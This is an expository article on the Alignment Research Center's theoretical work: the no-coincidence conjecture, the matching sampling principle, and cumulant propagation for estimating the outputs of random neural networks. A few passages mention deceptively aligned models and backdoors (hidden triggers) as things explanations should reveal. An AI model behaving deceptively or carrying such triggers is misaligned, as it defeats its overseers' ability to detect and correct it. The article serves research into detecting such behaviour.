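For n = 20, this is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. ARC's suggested random circuit has n² layers of n gates, and each gate rearranges the eight possible values of three bits. At that size there are at most about 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, so by Hilton's rule we shouldn't expect even one to have the property by luck. Yet some do, such as the circuit that flips every bit, which turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. A short description of that circuit is enough to explain why it has the property.

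ARC first tried simpler versions. One used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output was always 1. This version failed because many random circuits give the same output for every input, so the property isn't surprising. The verifier also didn't need advice, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs. In the reversible version, the inputs that would disprove P are too rare for sampling to find when n is large.

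The advice doesn't have to be a proof, because the 99% condition lets V wrongly accept some circuits. For any ordinary circuit, one can build a reversible circuit that has the property P exactly when the original never outputs 1. If V never accepted a circuit without P, short advice would therefore prove that a circuit never outputs 1. This would imply that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists don't believe. An example of a circuit V might wrongly accept is one that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Such a circuit has about a 37% chance of having P, so V has to accept this structure as sufficient grounds, even though most circuits of this kind don't have P.

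ARC thinks the conjecture is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A proof might also be unsatisfying, because V could work even if the advice described no structure in the circuit. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. If the conjecture were false for a substantial reason, ARC says it might lose confidence that networks are explainable and change direction.

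### Random networks as a baseline

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, in which case a striking pattern in its outputs would be a coincidence.

They tracked how similar the network's responses to two different inputs are, layer by layer. Suppose that the sums entering a layer have correlation k across the two inputs. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the correlation at the next layer is

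C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

where σ is the non-linear function, z is a standard normal variable, and z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation k. For two unrelated inputs, k is 0, and the formula reduces to the square of σ's average divided by the average of its square. For ReLU, this is 0.159/0.5, or about 0.32. The next two layers raise the correlation to 0.49 and 0.60, and it continues towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore responds to almost all inputs in nearly the same way.

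This changes if we subtract ReLU's average on standard normal inputs, about 0.399, from its output. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and continues towards 0. Dunbar and Aaronson show that correlations fall towards 0 for exactly those non-linear functions whose average on such inputs is zero. Tanh, an S-shaped function, already has an average of zero.

They then propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposed coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. But as stated, this isn't rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such inputs is exactly 1. If different inputs gave independent outputs, about 37% of networks would have none. All of these networks would need advice that V accepts, but the conjecture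 allows such advice for at most 1% of networks. Considering only half the outputs would fix this, since the expected number would then be 2^(n/2).

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They also point out that the outputs of their networks may be less independent than those of reversible circuits. Even so, their result shows that a regularity is surprising only relative to what we would expect from that kind of network. A deep ReLU network that gives nearly the same output for every input needs no special explanation, but a tanh network that did so would need one.

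### "Barack" and "Obama"

Unlike circuits and random networks, a trained language model contains facts about the world. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". Matolcsi, who published a series of criticisms of ARC's plans in 2025, argues that the full explanation of this would include the 2008 election and the whole history behind it, none of which is in the network. For anyone explaining the network, it is a brute fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". ARC calls such facts empirical regularities.

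Matolcsi sees no clear line between empirical regularities that we can take as given and facts that we have to explain. Suppose a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. We could call that an empirical regularity too, and leave it unexplained. But a deceptively aligned model would show the same regularity, and deceptive alignment is what ARC most wants to detect.

At the time, ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line. A search for explanations would have a limited computing budget and a loss function that rewarded it for explaining important things, and it would treat simple regularities as axioms. The search would have to divide its effort sensibly, a problem known as capacity allocation. Matolcsi gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. Deriving both facts from gravity would normally give a better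 explanation. But a search that rewarded such connections could use its whole budget rediscovering physics that the model hasn't learned, and never explain the deception.

Matolcsi doubts that the obvious remedy, explaining only as much as the model itself has learned, even makes sense for the small networks ARC was studying, such as one trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Many facts about a model's workings may also have explanations that the model doesn't use, just as many facts about human psychology have explanations that people don't use.

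One defence of ARC's plan is that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive from a general rule, yet training produces a workable balance. A good loss function for explanations might produce a similar balance. Matolcsi finds the comparison unconvincing because training only has to produce good predictions, while an explanation has to reveal deception even when doing so makes the predictions no better and the explanation no simpler.

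### Explaining everything in a closed system

Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC, that Matolcsi's concern made sense when ARC was willing to treat some logical facts as brute. ARC had considered doing this for the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agreed that if the value of a queen could be a brute fact, it was hard to say why "the model tells the truth" couldn't be one too.

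ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has to be explained. If a chess program becomes 96% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to derive that figure from the two programs. ARC accepts brute facts only when the inputs come from an unknown distribution, such as text written by people.

Christiano also says that ARC no longer needs capacity allocation to explain such systems. Instead of a separate argument for each quantity, ARC now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation and π is a single explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network itself. ARC doesn't have to decide which unstructured details to include in π, because the estimator handles them with more computation. A very specific question may need additional advice, roughly as long as the question.

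For real data, Christiano proposes first learning facts about the data, with a preference for simpler ones, and then deriving the network's behaviour from them. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a small set of weights represents it. The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner looking for simple facts about the data would have no reason to adopt it.

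The reply does prevent ARC from excusing a failed explanation in a closed system, such as a network that plays chess against a known program, by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. In the original example, the network's choice of "Obama" after "Barack" follows from its weights, and an explanation should account for it. People usually write "Obama" next, but this is a fact about the data. Explaining why the network predicts text well requires both facts.

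But the reply leaves open how to separate the two in a real model, where the same weights store facts about the world and carry out the reasoning that uses them. Christiano acknowledges that ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to model, which is a form of capacity allocation. He suggests modelling everything needed to predict the training loss, since this should cover anything the model could have learned. ARC hasn't tested this and plans to work on closed systems first. One of its researchers conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the issue, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

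The reply also relies more heavily on the no-coincidence principle, because it requires every closed system to have an explanation of manageable size. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls this a philosophically bold bet but thinks it is very likely to succeed. There is little direct evidence for it in trained networks. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account of its research, Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice.

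ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, a short program containing the rules, the training method and a random seed reproduces its weights exactly. But running that program means repeating the training, so the advice might have to be a series of longer programs that each take less time to run.

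Even if good advice always exists, it may be impossible to find by inspecting the finished network. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of them could reveal how the network works. ARC therefore wants to watch networks as they train and record each piece of structure as it forms.

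## Judging an explanation by whether it beats random sampling

Surprise accounting can rank explanations, but it doesn't specify how accurate the resulting estimates should be. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the accuracy of random sampling as the target. By this standard, an explanation of a network is good enough if an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling would in the same computing time. ARC's matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation of this kind.

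### Three independent conditions

ARC mainly wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a detector reads the model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output is the probability of catastrophe. Developers could search for inputs that raise this average and train the model to lower it, but they would have to estimate it at every step. If the detector is a team of AI models that investigates each output at length, even one sample could take a lot of compute.

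In ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each true for one input in a million, knowing the structure reduces the number of runs needed from about 10¹⁸ to about three million, a million for each condition. But the estimate would be very rough, because a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition, which would make the estimated product 0. With 100 million runs for each condition, each estimate would typically be within 10% of the truth, and the product within about 17%. Sampling the whole system to the same accuracy would still take about a hundred billion times as many runs.

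The advantage over random sampling depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, testing each one separately would give the same results, but the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An explanation therefore has to identify the conditions and show how they are related.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* compares this approach to building bridges. Engineers calculate how a particular bridge will cope with heat, traffic and storms, rather than just pointing out that bridges rarely collapse. A failure rate of one in a million in testing would be too high for an AI model that billions of people use for years.

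This calculation is only partly mechanistic by ARC's rule. Multiplying the probabilities relies on the structure of the system, but measuring each one on a million inputs assumes that other inputs are similar. A fully mechanistic estimator would also have to derive the three probabilities, which ARC suggests could further reduce the computation needed.

### The principle, quantifier by quantifier

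ARC first stated a simplified version of the principle. Let M be an architecture, meaning the layout of a network without its weights, and let θ be the weights. Together they define a function M_θ that takes n random bits and returns a number. In the catastrophe example, M_θ would include the detector. M_θ can begin with a generator that turns the random bits into, say, pictures of animals, so the rest of the model can receive structured inputs.

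The simplified version makes three nested claims:

1. For every architecture M, there is an estimator G_M.
2. For all weights θ, there is an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.
3. For every tolerance ε > 0, G_M(θ, π, ε) runs in the time of about 1/ε² runs of the network (up to a constant factor), has a squared error of at most ε² · Var[M_θ(x)], and is mechanistic.

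The same estimator has to work for all weights, including weights chosen to make estimation difficult, so it can't rely on facts about one particular network. Those facts go into π, which ARC also calls advice. For a given network, the same advice has to work for every tolerance.

The limits on time and error come from sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives a mean squared error of ε² times the variance. For the two-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on standard normal inputs, ε = 0.1 allows 100 runs and a squared error of 0.0036. An estimator can do much better here without any advice, because the average output for any input weights a and b is exactly (|a| + |b|)/√(2π), but large networks have no such formula.

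Random sampling itself meets the limits on time and average error, so the principle would be trivial without the requirement to be mechanistic. ARC hasn't formally defined that requirement.

### What advice contains

Advice is a string of bits with no required format. Hilton uses backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network behave differently, to explain why an estimator needs it. There may be no efficient way to discover a backdoor by inspecting the weights, but an estimator can take the backdoor into account once the advice describes it. In practice, advice might be a simpler way of writing one of the network's matrices, or a list of which covariances between units are worth tracking when there isn't time to compute them all.

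ARC gives two reasons for limiting the length of the advice. It wants to learn the advice while the network trains, so updating the advice shouldn't take much longer than updating the weights. It also thinks that a network with far more structure than its weights have room for would be an outrageous coincidence of the kind that Gowers's no-coincidence principle rules out.

The simplified version is flawed because π can be any short string, including one that contains the network's average output. The estimator can copy that value, which would meet the limits on time and error without explaining anything.

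ARC's solution is to ask many questions about the same network. The function now has two inputs, a context c and the random input x, and the estimator has to find the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The full principle keeps the nested claims above but changes the limit on error:

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

For a chess program, c could be a starting position, x could determine the opponent's random choices, and the output could be 1 if the program wins. The advice would have to help the estimator find the program's chance of winning from a typical position. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, but advice for a network with 330,000 weights has room for perhaps a few hundred thousand answers.

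The new limit applies to the average error over contexts, not to the error in each one. If c could be any computer program and the network ran it, an estimator that was accurate for every c would have to understand every program without advice, since the advice can't depend on c. ARC considers this too much to ask. The solution works only if the answer varies with c. If the average were 0.49 in every context, the advice could still contain that number, and only the requirement to be mechanistic would rule this out.

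### Why ARC conjectures only a match

ARC's argument for the principle starts with a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for its average output, but the true average is about 0.49. About 10,000 random samples are enough to detect the difference. ARC argues that if the difference is too large to be due to chance, some structure must explain it, and the advice can describe that structure.

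Different parts of the circuit may use the same input. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) returns 1 on 1/8 of inputs. Treating the two halves as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, because this counts x₂ twice. An estimator given advice that x₂ is shared can correct its answer without running the circuit.

The output might instead depend only on the first ten bits. That leaves 1,024 cases, and the circuit might return 1 on 49% of them by chance. The advice should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49%, because that figure has no explanation. The estimator can find it by running all 1,024 cases.

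With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the cases and assume the rest are split evenly. If the outputs are effectively coin flips, its typical error is about 0.011, compared with about 0.022 for sampling 512 random inputs. Knowing which bits matter therefore only halves the error, and no explanation could do much better, because the unchecked cases follow no pattern. This is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general.

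Sampling is hard to beat only when the number of runs is a substantial fraction of the number of unexplained cases. With ten runs, sampling the circuit would typically be off by 0.16, while the mechanistic estimate would be off by about 0.016. With 1,024 runs, the mechanistic estimate is exact, while sampling is still typically off by 0.016.

ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks because they contain a lot of structure. It hopes that a method that matches sampling even when there is little structure to use will do far better when there is more, though the principle doesn't guarantee this. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes the stronger conjecture that, for all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with additional computation than the best empirical method.

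### Finding the advice during training

The main version of the principle states only that suitable advice exists. Such advice wouldn't help anyone who couldn't find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version.

In this version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, θ = T(s). The seed determines the starting weights and the random choice of examples at each step. Every T must have an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice, π = E(s), in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator must meet the same limits as before, except that its error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

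Because E has the seed, it can follow the whole training process. As each step adds structure to the weights, E can add a description of that structure to the advice. This is a formal version of ARC's plan to watch networks as they train. If finding the explanation takes as long as training the network, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

The main version is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can search for the weights that are hardest to estimate and E for the most helpful advice. ARC thinks that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E can succeed within a similar limit. Christiano considers this much riskier than the claim that explanations exist, and gives less than a 50% chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

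### Whether anyone has to check the advice

In compact proofs, a false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because a verifier checks the explanation against the weights. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check its advice, so false advice can lead to a wrong answer.

ARC thinks this is acceptable when E produces the advice during training. A solution would already guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average over training runs. Requiring the estimator to check its advice could also exclude information it needs. Suppose the training algorithm tries a huge number of random weights and keeps those with the highest average output. That average will be higher than you would expect from the network's structure. E has access to the search, so it can state in the advice that the weights are unusual, but it has no short proof of this.

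ARC takes the same view of the main version, where the advice doesn't come from any process that monitored the training. If there were 1,000 bits of weights and each setting gave an unrelated random function, then of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible functions, the one whose average is furthest from one half would be about 37 standard deviations away. If somebody chose the weights because their function has this extreme average, ARC allows the advice to include that fact.

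This qualifies the rule that advice describes structure and leaves out chance. In ARC's more careful version, advice should leave out accidents but include oddities that arose from how someone chose the weights.

One could require the advice to be checkable and give the estimator more time to compensate. In the example with random functions, multiplying the estimator's time by the length of θ would be enough. But that would be a thousandfold increase when θ has 1,000 bits, and at least a trillionfold increase for a network with a trillion weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

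However, the guarantee for unchecked advice limits only the average squared error over training runs, so one run in a thousand could still have a squared error a thousand times the limit. Developers who have trained a single expensive model would want to know whether theirs is that run, and they couldn't find out from the guarantee.

### A single estimator for every program

The principle covers every architecture, including a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. Here θ is a program, and ARC stops it after a million steps so that running time isn't an issue. The principle then implies that a single estimator can find the average output of any such program, given advice about how the program works.

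Solving this case would solve the others, because anyone can rewrite a network as a program only slightly longer than its weights and then use the estimator for programs.

ARC also considers a version without advice, in which c is a randomly chosen program and there is no θ. A crude estimator might do well at first because most random programs do nothing interesting, but the average error has to keep falling as the estimator gets more time. Every program contributes to that average, so the estimator must eventually be right even about a particular 100-bit program that might have a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. ARC calls the version without advice arguably bold, because the estimator would probably have to search systematically for structure.

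These cases suggest a way to prove the principle. One would first find an estimator that needs no advice for programs that nobody can compress efficiently. For any other program, the advice would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the original, and the estimator would analyse that instead. This relies on the idea that any structure that could mislead an estimator would also make the program compressible. The Alignment Research Center has since said that this doesn't quite work as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is hard to reverse, and it could then be more useful to compress the scrambled result.

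Because the principle covers every architecture, ARC can also almost remove ε from it. The average of a network's outputs on m random inputs is itself a function of those inputs, with the same mean as the network but a variance m times smaller. Matching a single run of that function is therefore equivalent to matching m samples of the original network. The argument has a gap because each m gives a different architecture, which might need its own estimator, whereas the full principle requires a single estimator that works for every ε.

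A mechanistic estimator should also be able to match more sophisticated forms of sampling, because we can apply the same principle to a whole sampling procedure, treating the procedure as the function and its random choices as the input. Hilton confirms that the strongest versions of the conjecture require mechanistic estimates to outperform any sampling method.

### What the comparison with sampling measures

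ARC says it previously had no benchmark for deciding when its methods were good enough. It can now compare an estimator with sampling in an experiment or prove a limit on the estimator's error. This makes failures visible too, as in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, which describes estimators that roughly match sampling on two kinds of random problem but fall behind on a third. The standard is also concrete enough to base a public contest on.

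Hilton prefers the new standard to counting bits of surprise because accurate estimates have an obvious use, whereas it was never clear why an explanation had to meet the earlier requirements. Some evidence suggests that the change helped. In 2022 ARC published the general method behind its best algorithm for random networks, but it says it found the details that made the method accurate only after it set out to beat sampling.

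Matching sampling is too weak a test for rare events, though. In the example with three conditions, the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸, but the squared error allowed for three million runs corresponds to a typical error of about 6 × 10⁻¹³, more than half a million times larger. An estimator that always returned 0 would pass this test, and would keep passing for up to about 10¹⁸ runs. To distinguish such a probability from zero, ARC needs the much larger advantage over sampling that it expects on structured networks.

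Beating simple sampling also doesn't prove that an estimator is mechanistic. Hilton describes experiments that tested methods for estimating how often a language model with one to four layers would rank a particular unlikely word first. Each method had enough computing time to run the model about 100,000 times. The true probabilities, which the researchers measured by running the models a billion times, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

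ARC's best method based on the model's internals split the activations in the last hidden layer into two parts and treated them as independent. It could then get n² artificial examples from n runs by combining the first part from one run with the second part from another. This method beat simple sampling, but two forms of importance sampling did better. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects for this. ARC doesn't count it as mechanistic because it still generalises from the inputs it has tried.

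The comparison therefore can't replace a definition of "mechanistic". ARC suggests asking whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling as a simple check, but admits that this isn't entirely correct. Hilton says that a formal definition would make the work much easier, but that the work may succeed without one.

The standard also doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation. Hilton says "explanation" may be a poor word for something whose only purpose is to make deductive estimates possible. Researchers who want readable explanations could still use the standard to test them. "It computes the absolute value" would pass easily, because it gives the two-unit network's exact average output for many known input distributions. An account of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 would be harder to test, because someone would first have to turn it into advice, and the resulting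 estimate would also depend on whatever the account leaves out.

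## Predicting random networks from their weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has come closest to meeting this standard with untrained networks. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published an algorithm that estimates the average output of a randomly initialised MLP from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be to keep the estimates accurate as training changes the weights.

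### One network, all its inputs

Each network has n inputs, L hidden layers of n units, and n outputs. Its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps activations at about the same scale from layer to layer. The inputs are independent and standard normal. Given the weights, the algorithm must estimate the average of each output over the input distribution.

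Theorists more often fix the inputs and average over the weights, as Dunbar and Aaronson did when they calculated how similarly a random network responds to two inputs. Physicists call this an annealed average. Here it would always be 0, because the weights into each output are as likely to be negative as positive. Wu and colleagues instead want the average over inputs for one particular network, called a quenched average. In a wide network with one hidden layer, this is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, and you can tell which only from the weights.

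The problem falls under the average-case form of the matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center states for random instances of an architecture. The random weights take the place of the context c. Nobody has selected or trained them, so they have no structure for advice to describe.

### Cumulants

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. It describes the activations in one layer with summary statistics called cumulants, and uses them to calculate the cumulants for the next layer.

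A first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X. A second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y, or the variance if they are the same variable. Cumulants of every order follow from one rule. To find the average of a product, divide its factors into groups in every possible way, multiply the cumulants of the groups, and add up the results. For two factors, this gives

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

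Presuming independence means keeping the first term and dropping the second. Three factors can be grouped in five ways, and κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances don't account for. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero. The ReLU of a standard normal variable has a third cumulant of about 0.326, which is positive because the distribution has a long right tail.

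A few cumulants are enough in a wide network. Each unit's input is a sum of n activations, each multiplied by a small random weight, so it is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Its third-order cumulants are typically of size 1/n, and higher ones shrink faster as the network gets wider.

### From one layer to the next

Passing cumulants through the weights is exact. If the activations in a layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the weight matrix is W, then the sums entering the next layer have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. For the two-unit network, this gives an output variance of 0.363. Cumulants of order r must be multiplied by W r times, once along each index, which takes about n^(r+1) operations for layers of width n.

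The non-linear function is harder. Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a sum of polynomials chosen to be uncorrelated with each other on Gaussian inputs. The first few are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If z is standard normal, the expansion of ReLU begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1)

The first number is ReLU's average. The second is its average slope, which is 0.5 because ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

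Now take two ReLU units whose incoming sums are standard normal with correlation c. Since the polynomials are uncorrelated, the covariance of the two activations has a simple expansion:

c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

For c = 0.1, the first two terms are 0.025 and 0.0008, and the remaining terms add up to less than a millionth. In the first layer of a network of width 256, the correlation between two units is typically around 1/16, so the series converges even faster.

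### When a unit appears twice

A unit's variance is its covariance with itself, so here c = 1. The same two terms now give 0.250 + 0.080 = 0.330, while the true variance is 0.341. This 3% underestimate applies to every unit. The variance of a sum in the next layer depends on these variances multiplied by squared weights, which are all positive, so the errors can't cancel, however wide the network is. Errors in the covariances between different units do mostly cancel, because the weights that multiply them have random signs.

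Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated units separately. They expand not only the activation function but also its powers. The average of ReLU(z)² is exactly 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.159, gives the correct variance of 0.341. The same idea works for higher cumulants. If X appears twice, they use

κ(X, X, Y) = κ(X², Y) − 2κ(X)κ(X, Y)

and expand X² directly. They call cumulants such as κ(X², Y) power cumulants.

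A second correction applies when K, the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks in full, is odd. Cumulants of order K + 1 in which the units come in pairs are as large as those of order K. The algorithm also tracks the total of these paired cumulants as a single number. For K = 1, this is the sum of the variances in the layer.

Both corrections came from the theoretical analysis of the error. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

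For K = 2, the whole algorithm is short:

1. Start with the inputs' means of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. Use the weights to calculate the means, variances and covariances of the sums entering the next layer.
3. For each unit, calculate the mean and variance of ReLU applied to a Gaussian with that unit's mean and variance.
4. For each pair of different units, multiply their covariance by the average slope of ReLU at each unit. If both have mean 0, a covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.025.
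5. Continue through the layers and return the means of the outputs.

With one hidden layer, the answer is exact because the first sums are Gaussian. Errors begin in the second hidden layer, whose inputs have passed through a ReLU.

### Higher orders

A more accurate estimate has to include the departures from a Gaussian. Three standard normal sums with pairwise correlations of 0.1 have a third-order cumulant of 0. After ReLU, the cumulant is about 0.003, mostly from products of two covariances. Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for such terms, each of which corresponds to a diagram linking the units, and keep only those that contribute enough to matter.

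Increasing K by one reduces the mean squared error by a factor of about n but multiplies the work by about n. The *factorised* version saves work by storing the highest-order cumulants more compactly, without changing the answer. The table shows how the number of operations grows with the width, leaving out constant factors:

| K | Mean squared error | Basic version | Factorised version | Sampling to the same error |
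|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The constant factors matter at realistic sizes. For K = 3, width 256 and four hidden layers, the main terms in Wu and colleagues' operation counts come to about 57 billion for the basic version and 11 billion for the factorised one, a saving of about fivefold instead of 256-fold.

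### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about these algorithms. Both assume a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and random weights, as above. The tolerance ε may depend on the width n but may not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n, which keeps K bounded.

Under these conditions, Theorem 5.1 guarantees an estimator whose mean squared error, averaged over random weights, is O(ε²), meaning at most a constant multiple of ε². It runs in time O(n²/ε²). This basic algorithm matches sampling, which needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each to reach the same error.

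Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that ε² is O(1/n²). The factorised algorithm then runs in time O(n/ε²), a factor of n faster than sampling.

These guarantees are weaker than the table might suggest, because K has to be a whole number. For an error slightly below 1/n², K = 2 isn't quite accurate enough, so we have to use K = 3. The basic version then takes n⁴ operations, about the same as sampling. The factorised version takes n³, which gives the guaranteed factor of n. For larger errors, K is 1 or 2 and factorising doesn't save anything.

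The theorems cover only polynomial activation functions, so they don't apply to the ReLU networks in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues expect that more work would extend the proofs to general activation functions. The theorems also don't specify how wide a network must be before the algorithm has an advantage. And the average error over random weights can be low even if the errors are large for a few networks.

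### How well it works in practice

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages.

At width 256 with four hidden layers, the paper's best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling at K = 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly, was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling. Results for two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh, were similar to those for ReLU.

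The algorithm does badly in narrow networks, where increasing K can even make the estimate worse. Depth is also a problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the mean squared error is at most

c_K · (L/n)^K

where c_K depends only on K. If so, doubling the number of layers at K = 3 could make the error eight times larger, and the network would have to be twice as wide to compensate. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, and the Alignment Research Center has started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs.

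All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but it was often slower in deeper ones. A small share of the operations took most of that time, because Wu and colleagues had implemented them inefficiently in Python. The code also calculates many cumulants more than once, even though reordering a cumulant's units doesn't change it. The published operation counts leave out this repetition, so they are for a more efficient program than the one that was run. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of the gap.

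### Training on the estimates

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so one can also use them for training. In what Wu and colleagues call mechanistic distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a random "teacher" without seeing any examples. Both networks had four hidden layers, with 16 units per layer in the teacher and 8 in the student.

To calculate the loss, they treated the two networks as one larger network whose halves receive the same input. If A is an output of the teacher and B the corresponding output of the student, then

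E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Cumulant propagation with K = 2 estimates everything on the right. Gradient descent then adjusts the student's weights to lower the estimated loss.

This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a similar amount of arithmetic per step. One likely reason is that the student's weights stop being random once training begins, so the accuracy guarantees no longer apply. Another is that cumulant propagation has no sampling noise but can err in the same direction at every step, which keeps pushing the weights the wrong way. The errors in sampled losses can cancel over many steps because those losses are right on average.

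Even if they were equally efficient, the two kinds of training could produce different models. Ordinary training may never sample a rare, very harmful event, and then the model doesn't learn to avoid it. A mechanistic estimate could account for the event even if no one had seen it happen.

### Half-spaces and random products

Before it had the result for MLPs, ARC worked on a simpler problem. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, which consists of all points on that direction's side of a flat boundary through the origin. The problem is to find the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that k ReLU units in the first layer of a random network are all active at once.

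Treating the half-spaces as independent gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ. The Alignment Research Center improves on this by building a polynomial one half-space at a time. It starts with the constant function 1, multiplies it by a function that is 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside, and replaces the result with the best low-degree polynomial approximation. It then repeats the multiplication and approximation for each remaining half-space. The new estimate is the average of the final polynomial, which one can calculate exactly.

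Suppose two half-spaces have directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1, with a dot product of 0.1. For a standard normal point x, the best linear approximation to the first half-space is 0.5 + 0.399(v₁ · x). Multiplying this by the second half-space and taking the average gives 0.25 + 0.159 × 0.1, or about 0.2659. The true answer is also 0.2659 to four decimal places, while assuming independence would give 0.25.

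*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this method to other problems of the form

E over x [F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x)]

where the c's are random. In the half-space problem, F is 1 if x is in the half-space and 0 if it isn't. In random #3-SAT, x is a way of assigning true or false to a set of variables, and each c is a condition such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". A single condition holds for 7/8 of assignments. The problem is to find how many assignments satisfy all of them.

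The general method alternates between two steps. The deduction step multiplies in the next factor exactly, and the projection step simplifies the result to keep it manageably small. Cumulant propagation has roughly the same form, since it calculates the next layer's cumulants and drops those that aren't worth the computation. For random products, ARC can work out in advance what to drop. The remaining factors are drawn from a known distribution, so ARC can use linear algebra to find which parts of the current function are likely to affect the final average, and the projection keeps only those.

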